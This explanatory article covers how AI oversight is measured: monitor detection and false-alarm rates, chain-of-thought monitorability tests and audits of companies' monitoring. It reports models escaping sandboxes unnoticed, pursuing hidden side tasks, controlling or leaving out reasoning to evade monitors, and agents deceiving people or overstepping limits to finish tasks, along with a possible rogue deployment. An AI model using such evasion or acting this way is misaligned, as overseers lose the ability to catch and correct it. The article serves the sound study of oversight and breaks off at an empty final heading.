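# Measuring AI Oversight: Open Standards and the Governance of Independent Evaluation

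## What measuring AI oversight means

AI oversight means watching what an AI system does, noticing when something is wrong and being able to step in. People and software share this work. The need for it has grown with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own by writing code, browsing the web and operating other software. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a British government research body), states that developers cannot yet guarantee that such systems will behave as intended. Recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that they sometimes do not.

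Measuring AI oversight means assessing whether anyone would notice if an AI system misbehaved, and whether they could still do something about it. This is separate from testing whether the system misbehaves. For example, a company can have a good safety record without any oversight if its agent behaves well and nobody is watching it.

Definitions of oversight differ slightly in the period they cover. In UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, oversight includes auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Taylor and colleagues leave out the work before release. Monitoring in use is the easiest part to quantify, and it involves most of the tools and processes.

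### Monitors, reviewers and outsiders

Oversight has three layers, and a measurement of one says little about the others.

Automated monitors carry out most AI oversight. A monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reviews an AI system's actions or written reasoning and flags anything that looks wrong. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI models as monitors during training, testing and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents. Some monitors review only an agent's actions, such as the commands it runs. Others also read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes while it works. A monitor can also use the messages that agents send each other, or activations, the numbers inside the model as it computes.

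Large developers use several layers of monitors. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal agents that starts with activation probes, which are small detectors that read the model's internal state. The next layers are an AI reviewer, an AI agent that investigates and a further stage of automated investigation, followed by people.

The human layer is the people who respond to a monitor's flags. A flag is useful only if it sets off an automatic safeguard or reaches someone who can judge whether the problem is real, then stop the agent or repair the damage. Even a monitor with excellent test results is worth very little if it sends its flags to an inbox nobody opens. Human reviewers also make mistakes and have limited time. Laws that require "human oversight" of certain AI systems mostly concern this layer.

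The remaining layer consists of outsiders, namely third-party evaluators, auditors and government institutes. They check whether a company's monitors and reviewers work as the company claims, and they can tell the public what they find. They do not usually watch the company's agents from day to day.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which one can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor and colleagues say more bluntly that a system is monitorable to the extent that it can be caught. People confuse monitorability with the quality of the monitor, but it is a property of the system being monitored. The same monitor might do well on a model that reasons at length in plain English and badly on one that writes almost nothing down. In practice, monitorability and monitor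 quality are hard to separate, because a tester needs a particular monitor to measure monitorability, and a weak one will make a transparent system look hard to monitor.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Redwood Research and other organisations recommended reading models' reasoning as a safety method, but acknowledged that it misses some misbehaviour, as does every other known form of AI oversight. It is therefore useful to know how much each method misses.

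### Benchmarks, evaluations, audits and standards

In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-rights nonprofit, Bogen (2025) complained that auditing, evaluation, assurance and red-teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points) are often used interchangeably and risk losing their meaning. This matters because a company that says outsiders have "audited" its system may mean that three people tried to break it for a week.

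*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. It defines evaluation more broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation behind it. An audit requires a qualified party to systematically examine an organisation's records, technology and conduct, then give assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standard. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring them, so that different people can run the same test and compare results. A standard is a written specification of what to measure, how to measure it and how to report the result.

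Suppose a company claims that its monitors catch agents that try to switch off security software. A benchmark might consist of 500 recorded agent runs, some containing such an attempt. An evaluator could run the monitor on those recordings and also invent new attacks. An auditor would want to know whether the tested monitor is the one in daily use, whether it was running last month, and what staff did with its flags. A standard would define in advance what counts as an attempt, how many cases a fair test needs, and which results the company has to disclose.

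A standard is open when its owners publish its rules and anyone may use and criticise them. Not every test case has to be public. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, which is a real worry if developers can tune a monitor to the exact cases an evaluator will use to score it. To address this, the standard's owners can publish the method and reporting format while evaluators keep new test cases private.

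Bogen's recommendations suggest the minimum such a document should require. Assessors should disclose their methods, their assumptions and which version of the system they examined, and they should decide before running the test what result would be worrying. She also distinguishes the scope of an inquiry from its independence. A company can run a very specific test on itself, and an outsider can search for harms in an open-ended way. Either may be useful, but readers need to know which one took place.

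There is not yet a settled standard for the quality of AI oversight. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended developing standards to measure how well chains of thought can be monitored. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers the institute's help in establishing best practice that could later inform formal standards, and says the institute does not want to impose requirements. AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, so it applies more to evaluators than to the scores they report.

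### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and coverage

Three numbers describe most of what a monitor does. The detection rate is the share of real problems it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Coverage is the share of an organisation's AI activity that its oversight includes.

In a hypothetical company, AI agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts, each the full record of one task. Ten of them contain something harmful. A monitor with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate reads every transcript.

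| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful transcripts | 9 or 10 | 0 or 1 |
| 999,990 harmless transcripts | about 10,000 | about 990,000 |

Of the 10 harmful cases, the monitor catches 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 on average, so usually 9 or 10. It also raises 0.01 × 999,990, or about 10,000, false alarms on the harmless cases, so only about one flag in 1,050 is real. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag needs more than 800 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to check them all.

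Most flags are false alarms because harm is rare, and a better detection rate wouldn't fix that. For half of the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 100,000. This is presumably part of why developers use layers of monitors. Suppose a second, more careful monitor rechecks the roughly 10,000 flags, removing 99% of the false alarms and keeping 95% of the real cases. Reviewers then have about 100 false alarms and 9 real cases to check, which is manageable. But the combined detection rate drops to about 90%, because each layer misses some real cases.

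If the single monitor catches each harmful transcript independently with 95% probability, it still has about a 40% chance of missing at least one of the ten. Whether that is tolerable depends on what any missed transcript contains.

All of this assumed full coverage. Suppose one department runs its agents outside the monitoring system, so coverage is 80%. If harm is spread evenly, the monitor sees 8 of the 10 harmful transcripts and catches 7.6 on average, for a true detection rate of 76% across the company. If all ten are in the unmonitored department, it catches none, yet the company could still truthfully publish "95% detection" from its test. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), a proposal connected with the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, therefore treats coverage and detection capability as two claims that an evaluator must check separately.

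The three numbers also differ in how hard they are to obtain. A company can estimate its false-alarm rate from ordinary traffic, since nearly all of that traffic is harmless and people can review a sample of the flags. Measuring coverage requires a complete inventory of where agents run, which is tedious but possible. The detection rate is the hardest to measure because nobody can count the harmful transcripts that everybody missed, so testers have to supply harmful cases themselves. OpenAI uses recorded incidents and simulated attacks for this, alongside red-teaming and audits of its current internal traffic. A detection rate from such a test applies to real misbehaviour only to the extent that the test cases resemble it. Small tests add statistical uncertainty. A monitor that catches 19 of 20 staged attacks has scored 95%, but its true rate on attacks of that kind could plausibly be as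 low as 75%.

### From informal pilots to outside evaluation

Outside evaluation of advanced AI began without any of this apparatus. TIME reported that Beth Barnes left her research job at OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations. The team she went on to lead, first at the Alignment Research Center and then as METR, got early access to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-4 and did similar work on Anthropic's Claude, and many people took these evaluations for audits.

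METR corrected them in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a statement online by May 2024, writing that it "should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude". It described the work as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or as research collaborations, and gave three reasons. The work took place under non-disclosure agreements, so METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its findings would affect the decision to release. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, it could not fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen tasks, which can bring out hidden abilities) and never had the final version that OpenAI released. METR added that its priority was the science of evaluations, which it could pursue without being an auditor.

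The statement is unusually candid for an organisation that could have taken the credit. It also serves as a checklist, since a later standard might require any of the missing conditions. METR has kept to the distinction. Discussing its public evaluation of GPT-5, from which it had redacted some material, METR's Lucas Sato said that the redactions had not changed its conclusions and that such a review was reasonable for an output "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

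The usual argument for outside evaluation is that, although developers know their own systems best, their tests of those systems can be biased and hard to compare. Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, made this argument at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), saying that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Brundage and colleagues distinguish two problems with self-evaluation. The people who built a system may fail to imagine how it could go wrong, especially in a close-knit team. A company that wants to ship also has reason to press its safety staff to narrow a test or sign off early, even if every employee is brilliant and honest.

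Brundage and colleagues also point to testing by the British and American government institutes, which found safety issues that developers then fixed before release. This is decent evidence that outsiders find problems, but weaker evidence that insiders would have missed them. Self-assessment also has one large advantage, because a company can see everything about its own system and outsiders usually see little. However, the company has a stake in the result, which outsiders usually do not.

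By late 2026 the arrangements had become more serious. Safety testing still depended on developers choosing to work with outsiders, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) noted. In the same article Miriam Vogel, head of the nonprofit EqualAI, pointed out that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other deployers, which use systems built by others. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company as embedded evaluators. When critics called their access too narrow, the company replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

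### Where views divide

Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported doubts about both the state of the science and the independence of the people who practise it. These doubts correspond to the two questions people disagree on, which are what to measure and who governs the measuring. The second question has become political as well as technical. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk.

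Some researchers want to measure how well monitors can catch misbehavior by a given AI system, as UK AISI's tests and the metric proposed in *Monitoring Monitorability* do. Others want to assess a company's whole oversight operation, from how much it monitors to how people respond, because a model that is easy to monitor offers no protection if nobody monitors it.

People disagree about who should govern independent evaluation. Some would let developers choose evaluators and agree terms with them, since developers control the access and can start now. Supporters of common conditions, such as those in AEF-1, would hold every evaluator to the same minimum terms of independence, access and publication, whoever hires them. Brundage and colleagues want an audit profession with accreditation, a body that supervises the auditors, and ways of paying them that make them less dependent on the companies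 they examine. Others want public authorities to set the standard and check that companies meet it. California and dozens of countries already want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

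## The case for testing how well an AI system can be monitored

A model can become harder to monitor from one version to the next even if the company's monitoring software stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, reports that Astra's written reasoning gave monitors substantially less information than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could detect the change because it had run the same tests on both models.

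That comparison is the best argument for measuring oversight with shared technical tests. Anyone with enough access can repeat such a test, apply it to another company's model, and run it again a year later to look for a trend. Without tests, a decline in monitorability could easily go unnoticed. UK AISI warned in May 2026 that nobody routinely tracks many of the properties that oversight depends on. Developers have also asked for this kind of reporting. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

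### What current oversight depends on

For *Loss of Oversight*, the UK AISI report behind that warning, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities. The report concludes that oversight works today because of features of current AI systems that may well disappear.

Written reasoning is the most informative of these features, but monitors would lose it if developers moved to latent reasoning, in which a model thinks entirely through its internal numbers. Actions are cruder evidence, because monitoring them works best when the harm is obvious. Agents currently store notes and exchange messages as text, but future agents might store numbers that nobody can read, or keep learning between sessions. Activation probes, which read a model's internal state, could make up for some of these losses. Developers have begun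 to use simple probes in their products, but more advanced methods are still experimental.

The report identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could erode. It collects expert judgements, and the experts disagreed on important points, including whether latent reasoning will become dominant and whether watching actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. Taylor, giving a personal view, called present oversight "not great, not terrible", because people can usually catch current AI systems that deliberately do bad things. The argument made in May for measurement therefore rested on a forecast that fairly decent oversight would get worse.

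Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep measuring what a model can do before it writes anything down, whether its internal concepts shift during training (which could make probes harder to train), and how well it can bypass monitors. Developers should also state which of these properties their safety claims rely on and forecast whether the properties will last, so that a safety argument does not go out of date unnoticed. The paper also recommends keeping the most informative monitoring channels out of training, as an independent check.

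Behavioural tests cannot provide some of this information. Redwood Research (2026), an AI safety research nonprofit, proposed that companies regularly report how far their model designs allow hidden reasoning or hidden communication between agents, and that outsiders verify the reports. A design change could very quickly make a model much harder to monitor, and evaluators could not predict this from the previous year's trend.

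### Three kinds of test

Several research groups have reused the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan and colleagues published in December 2025. In each test, a model does a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did. Testers compare the monitor's answer with a label from a separate grader. They also vary whether the monitor sees only the model's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or everything.

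An intervention test changes the model's input, for example by adding a hint to a question, and checks whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. A process test uses problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems, and checks whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. An outcome-property test checks whether the monitor can recognise a property of the result that graders can verify, such as whether a coding agent cheated.

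Outcome-property tests come closest to what oversight is for. A model that fails to mention a hint may simply be bad at explaining itself. The tests OpenAI reports for Astra include science questions, medical queries, coding tasks meant to be impossible without cheating, actions that need a user's consent, and ShadeArena, in which an agent pursues a hidden side task during ordinary work.

### How the score works

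OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a paper that uses the same score, defines it as sensitivity times specificity, which means:

score = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Multiplying the two parts keeps a useless monitor from scoring well. A monitor that flags everything has a detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 1, so it scores 1 × (1 − 1) = 0. A monitor that never flags anything also scores 0. If the formula averaged the two parts, both monitors would score 0.5.

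But very different monitors can get the same score. The hypothetical company from the previous section has a million transcripts, ten of them harmful, and each flag takes five minutes of human review.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 95% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 5% |
| Score | 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405 | 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9405 |
| Harmful transcripts missed, on average | 0.5 | 0.1 |
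| False alarms | about 10,000 | about 50,000 |
| Review time | about 830 hours | about 4,170 hours |

Monitor B raises five times as many false alarms and catches 0.4 more harmful transcripts on average, so each additional catch takes more than 8,000 extra hours of review. That might be worthwhile if the agents help to run a power grid, but it would be absurd if they draft marketing emails. A standard that published only g-mean² would hide this choice from the people who have to make it. Publishing both rates next to the score would easily fix this.

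The score does not depend on how rare harm is, so it is suitable for comparing models but not, on its own, for predicting how much work reviewers will have.

Papers also use different versions of the score. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) scores its outcome-property tests with the geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, so both monitors in the table would get 0.97 instead of 0.94. For process tests, it reports only the detection rate. If every correct solution has to pass through known steps, a monitor can't raise a false alarm on a correct answer.

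A single run of an intervention test does not show whether a hint changed the model's answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) explains that this depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Testers therefore run the same problem many times with and without the hint and compare how often each answer appears. If a model gives a certain answer in 20 of 100 runs without the hint and in 80 of 100 runs with it, at least 60 of those 80 answers, or 75%, are due to the hint.

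*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) follows a different set of tests, MonitorBench, and divides the share of such answers that the monitor flags by the share due to the hint. A monitor that flags 60% of them scores 0.60 ÷ 0.75 = 0.8. A monitor that flags all 80 gets the maximum score of 1, because the formula is capped there and has no penalty for false alarms. This is a serious weakness if anyone uses the score to choose a monitor.

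Testers also have to discard questions on which the hint barely mattered. If they pick the questions and score the monitor on the same runs, they will favour questions where luck exaggerated the hint's effect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which compares a model called Beam with the openly available GLM-5.3-Flash, follows Guan and colleagues in using separate runs for picking questions and scoring the monitor.

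This filtering can leave very little to score. OpenAI drops an outcome-property result if it has fewer than three positive cases, and an intervention result if fewer than 10% of the questions show a detectable effect. Three is a low minimum, because a monitor's detection rate on three cases can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared two versions of Gemma, Google's open model, and got no results from the only public outcome-property dataset, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved in it. That is good news about the model, but it doesn't show whether a monitor would have caught misbehavior if it had occurred.

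### What the tests found for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI found that, on average across its tests, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Monitors that saw everything also did worse on Astra, but those that saw only actions did better.

Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. At the same effort setting, its reasoning is much shorter than Sol's and sometimes almost empty. Astra scored lower in nearly every test at medium effort. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, the gap mostly closed in ShadeArena, the coding tasks and one set of medical queries. It remained in another set of medical queries and a test of destructive actions.

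Both comparisons are legitimate. Comparing at equal effort is closer to what a user gets, while comparing at equal length shows how revealing the text is per word. A standard should require both, since a company could otherwise publish only the more flattering one.

The better result on actions is partly misleading. In two tests, Astra's final answers did disclose more often what had influenced them. In ShadeArena, however, its score rose because it was worse at concealing the side task, and OpenAI notes that it was no less inclined to conceal it. Some other differences were measurement errors. When staff read the cases on user consent, they found that most of the apparent misses were mismatches between the monitor and the grader. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these explanations, since a table of scores would not have shown any of this.

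OpenAI used Sol to monitor both models, so an older model was judging the newer, more capable Astra. In METR's early tests, more capable monitors were better at catching any given agent, and agents with hidden reasoning escaped detection more often as they became more capable relative to the monitor. Some of Astra's decline may therefore be due to the monitor being less capable than Astra. This is unlikely to be the main cause, because OpenAI traced most of the gap to missing or weakened evidence in the reasoning itself.

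### How much a model can work out without writing

A monitor cannot read reasoning that a model never writes down. Testers measure how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning by giving it problems of known difficulty and requiring an immediate answer. They report the result as a time horizon, which is the number of minutes humans need for problems that the model solves half the time.

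UK AISI measured Astra's time horizon on competition maths at 30.9 minutes and Sol's at 3.6 minutes, in results OpenAI published in September. Taylor and colleagues continue this work in the institute's December report. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of that report, without writing out any working, Astra can solve problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes. The highest figure for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

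*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a separate analysis with a broader set of tasks, puts the figure between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra was near the limit of what the test could measure, so the difference between 31 and 40 minutes means little. The jump from earlier models is harder to dismiss. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Within months, repeated testing showed that their forecast was much too slow.

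UK AISI acknowledges that Astra may have seen some of the maths problems during training, which would inflate its result. Maths is also only a stand-in for the behaviour that worries people. A model that can silently do 40 minutes' worth of competition maths may be unable to silently plan 40 minutes' worth of sabotage, and these tests don't show whether it can.

### How far a model controls what it writes

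Monitors that read a model's reasoning also work better if the model is bad at changing that reasoning on instruction. CoT-Control measures this with more than 13,000 tasks that combine ordinary questions with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase. OpenAI looked at reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and found that Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In UK AISI's evaluation, the figures were 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol.

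Both evaluations show that control has risen sharply, but their figures for Sol differ by a factor of three. Both figures may be right, since control depends heavily on the length of the reasoning and probably on the instruction. But comparing OpenAI's figure for one model with the institute's figure for another would be meaningless.

In the December results, recent models were better than older ones at leaving content out of their reasoning when testers told them to, but they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, 凤凰网 reports. The institute limits this finding to models following explicit instructions and gives no figures for how often it happens in ordinary use.

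Monitorability is distinct from both silent problem-solving and control over the text. *The First Few Tokens Matter* examined 12 models on six of the tests from Guan and colleagues and found that the relationship between control and monitorability depended on the instruction and the test. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls the two measures imperfect proxies, though it concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. In September, UK AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not directly test whether Astra does so and made no claim about the model's overall monitorability.

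The proxies are still worth tracking because they can help locate a problem before release. OpenAI saw control increase during Astra's reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour. Its later study linked greater control to reinforcement learning and to training on model-written data. The study also found that models which predict text better, and some with altered designs, could do more without writing. Developers can use these findings to look for ways to train the next model differently.

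### Detection from actions and from reasoning

In its December work, UK AISI also tested detection directly. It had models try to leave a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions without seeing their reasoning. In the least protected simulated sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, according to 凤凰网. The rate for models tested earlier was below 15%. A newer model code-named DERWENT, whose developer the institute did not disclose, reached 32%.

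These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The institute also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions. The 45% figure therefore covers only runs in a weak sandbox in which the model did not refuse, and it would be wrong to quote it as the chance that Mythos 5.2 escapes from a customer's system.

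The rate also combines two abilities, escaping and avoiding detection. If a model got better at escaping, the rate would rise even if the monitor caught the same share of successful escapes. METR had the same problem with its "percent uncaught" measure, so it also reported results for successful runs alone.

METR's tests give some idea of how much it helps a monitor to read an agent's reasoning as well as its actions. Each agent worked on one of six main tasks while trying to complete one of nine side tasks unnoticed. The monitor gave each run a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and METR set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 5% of innocent runs. When GPT-5 was the agent, monitors caught an average of 52% of successful side tasks without seeing its reasoning and 80% when they could read it. METR's opening summary gives a larger gain, of more than 50 percentage points. The agents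 had no special training or prompting in concealment, and METR calls the work early-stage.

Taylor and colleagues conclude from the December results that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. This seems right because the tests point so consistently in one direction, even though several of the individual numbers are shaky.

### What a common specification would fix

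Published tests already differ in ways that change the result, even when they use the same word for what they measure.

| Test | What the monitor sees | How false alarms count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reasoning, actions or everything | They reduce the score |
| *Monitorability as a Free Gift* | Reasoning | They reduce the score |
| METR | Outputs, with or without reasoning | The threshold holds them at 5% |
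| *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* | Reasoning, actions or everything | They have no effect in intervention tests |

A specification would first define the tasks, including their version, how graders label the results and when testers discard a weak case. For example, OpenAI requires an intervention to have a detectable effect on at least 10% of questions, while *Monitorability as a Free Gift* uses 5%. For intervention tests, *Learning to Be Monitored* keeps the model's sampling settings, the outcome check and the monitoring procedure the same with and without the intervention. Tasks also become too easy as models improve, so the owners of the standard would have to add harder ones and run old and new together for a while to keep results comparable across updates.

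Choosing the monitor is harder. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol, while *Monitorability as a Free Gift* mainly used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an older open model. Keeping one monitor for years makes scores comparable, but the monitor gradually falls behind the models it judges. Using the best monitor available avoids this problem, but scores from different years are no longer comparable. Running both is probably best. If the score falls with the old monitor but holds with the new one, companies need to upgrade their monitors. If it falls with both, the model being monitored is probably revealing less.

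Evaluators need to describe exactly what the monitor sees, because "reasoning" may mean the model's raw text or a summary of it. In METR's tests, seeing the reasoning helped monitors less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which METR had only summaries, although monitors caught that model very often anyway. When UK AISI tested Astra through the customer interface, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. The institute also found that Astra's raw reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases. A bank that sees only summaries cannot rely on a score that OpenAI obtained from the full text.

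METR sets the threshold by fixing the false-alarm rate, which is easier to interpret than a combined score. But a 5% rate is far too high for a company with a million transcripts, as the Monitor B example showed. A standard could ask for the detection rate at several false-alarm rates, perhaps 5%, 1% and 0.1%. The lowest would need thousands of innocent runs to estimate, which is practical because they are easy to produce.

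At the "medium" effort setting, Astra produces much less reasoning than Sol, so testers should publish the length of the reasoning alongside the setting. They should also record how much work they put into provoking misbehaviour.

None of these scores records when the monitor flagged the agent. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a monitor's purpose as stopping an agent before it can cause harm. A monitor that reads a finished transcript can have a perfect detection rate and still be too late to prevent harm, so a specification for live monitoring would also have to include a measure of how far the agent had got before it was flagged.

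## The case for assessing a company's whole oversight operation

Even a complete specification for model tests would leave out how a company uses its monitors, because that is not a property of the model. Assessing the company instead would cover which agents it monitors, how quickly staff review flags, who has the authority to stop an agent, and who can switch the monitoring off.

### How problems get through

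Suppose a company's monitoring covers 99.9% of its agents' activity, the monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs it sees, and staff respond correctly to 80% of those flags. The company then stops about 72% of problems:

share stopped = coverage × detection rate × correct responses = 0.999 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.72

With 1,000 harmful runs, the average result looks like this:

| Stage | Harmful runs that slip through here | Harmful runs still in hand |
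|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 1 | 999 |
| Detection | 100 | 899 |
| Human response | 180 | 719 |

The biggest loss comes from how staff respond, which a model test doesn't measure. A better monitor that catches 99% of what it sees would raise the total to 79%. Keeping the old monitor and getting staff to respond correctly 95% of the time would raise it to 85%. Full coverage would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

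The coverage figure matches one that OpenAI has published, and the other two are hypothetical. The rates can be multiplied only if each is measured on the cases that made it through the previous stage. If the company takes its 80% from a drill with obvious cases, the real figure for subtle sabotage is probably lower, because whatever made the problem hard for the monitor to spot may also make it hard for a person to judge.

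The example assumes that the monitoring never goes down. If an engineer turns it off for one week in a 13-week quarter, and harm is spread evenly across the quarter, the company stops only 66% of problems. If an agent can turn it off, that average is nearly useless, since the agent would presumably do so just before the behaviour that matters.

### What OpenAI reports about its own monitoring

OpenAI has published several of these figures for the coding agents its own staff use. It monitors 99.9% of their traffic, and people review the more severe cases within 30 minutes. When OpenAI released the figures, its monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which received the full conversation, including the agent's commands and chain of thought. The unmonitored traffic came mainly from bespoke or local setups, and OpenAI said it was working to close the gap.

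In the first five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of agent runs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many because staff were attacking the system to test it. These cases went to two teams, Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response and Investigation.

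A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which people can read properly. That compares well with the 10,000 false alarms per million transcripts at the hypothetical company described earlier. But a low number of alerts is reassuring only if the threshold is sensible, because a monitor that rarely raises an alert also creates little work for reviewers.

The 99.9% figure covers only internal coding agents, so it doesn't measure how much of OpenAI's other AI use anyone monitors. If it is a share of runs, the unmonitored 0.1% of 20 million is 20,000 runs. These come disproportionately from unusual setups, where standard safeguards may also be missing.

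OpenAI also compared the monitor with its employees and found that it flagged every interaction they had separately reported, as well as others. This is useful evidence, but the test is fairly easy to pass, since employees can only report what they notice. Behaviour that an agent hid from both the monitor and the staff would not appear in the comparison. In October 2026, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research finished three weeks of stress-testing OpenAI's monitoring and reported several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

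A thirty-minute delay is short for a security team, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. At the time of the disclosure, the system checked actions after they had happened. SecurityBrief New Zealand noted that a shorter delay could eventually allow checks beforehand.

### METR's assessment of four companies

OpenAI chose which of its own figures to publish, whereas METR, an outside organisation, gathered information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and drew its own conclusions in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The pilot covered 16 February to 16 March. METR also reviews risk reports that Anthropic writes about itself, but it chose the question for this pilot.

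METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It also wanted to know how well such a group could withstand the company's security and monitoring.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. METR also requested a wide range of non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.

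Some of this information would be almost impossible to get by testing a model. For example, the companies stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. This matters because a model trained to produce reassuring text could fool anyone who reads it. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies' information about model design also established that none of their most capable models could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down.

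METR then added its own evidence. It ran four of its benchmarks and two from elsewhere, and set eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's infrastructure. It collected incidents from public documents and private company reports, along with cases of cheating in its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it had done to hide this. METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour or to benchmarks meant to measure a model's tendency to misbehave. A METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic to test its monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

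Next, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made small corrections and additions in response to their comments. The companies had no right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its evaluations for approval.

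METR organised its findings as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity.

On means, METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if success was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

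The findings on opportunity concern oversight most directly. The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. METR judged that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work, because the strongest models still needed it for hard tasks.

METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

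GPT-6 Astra came out about six months after the assessment window closed, and it can solve much harder problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier models could. This weakens one of METR's main reasons for expecting monitors to work. It doesn't make METR's conclusion about March wrong, but nobody should use that conclusion to describe the companies' oversight in December.

### Why assess a company at intervals

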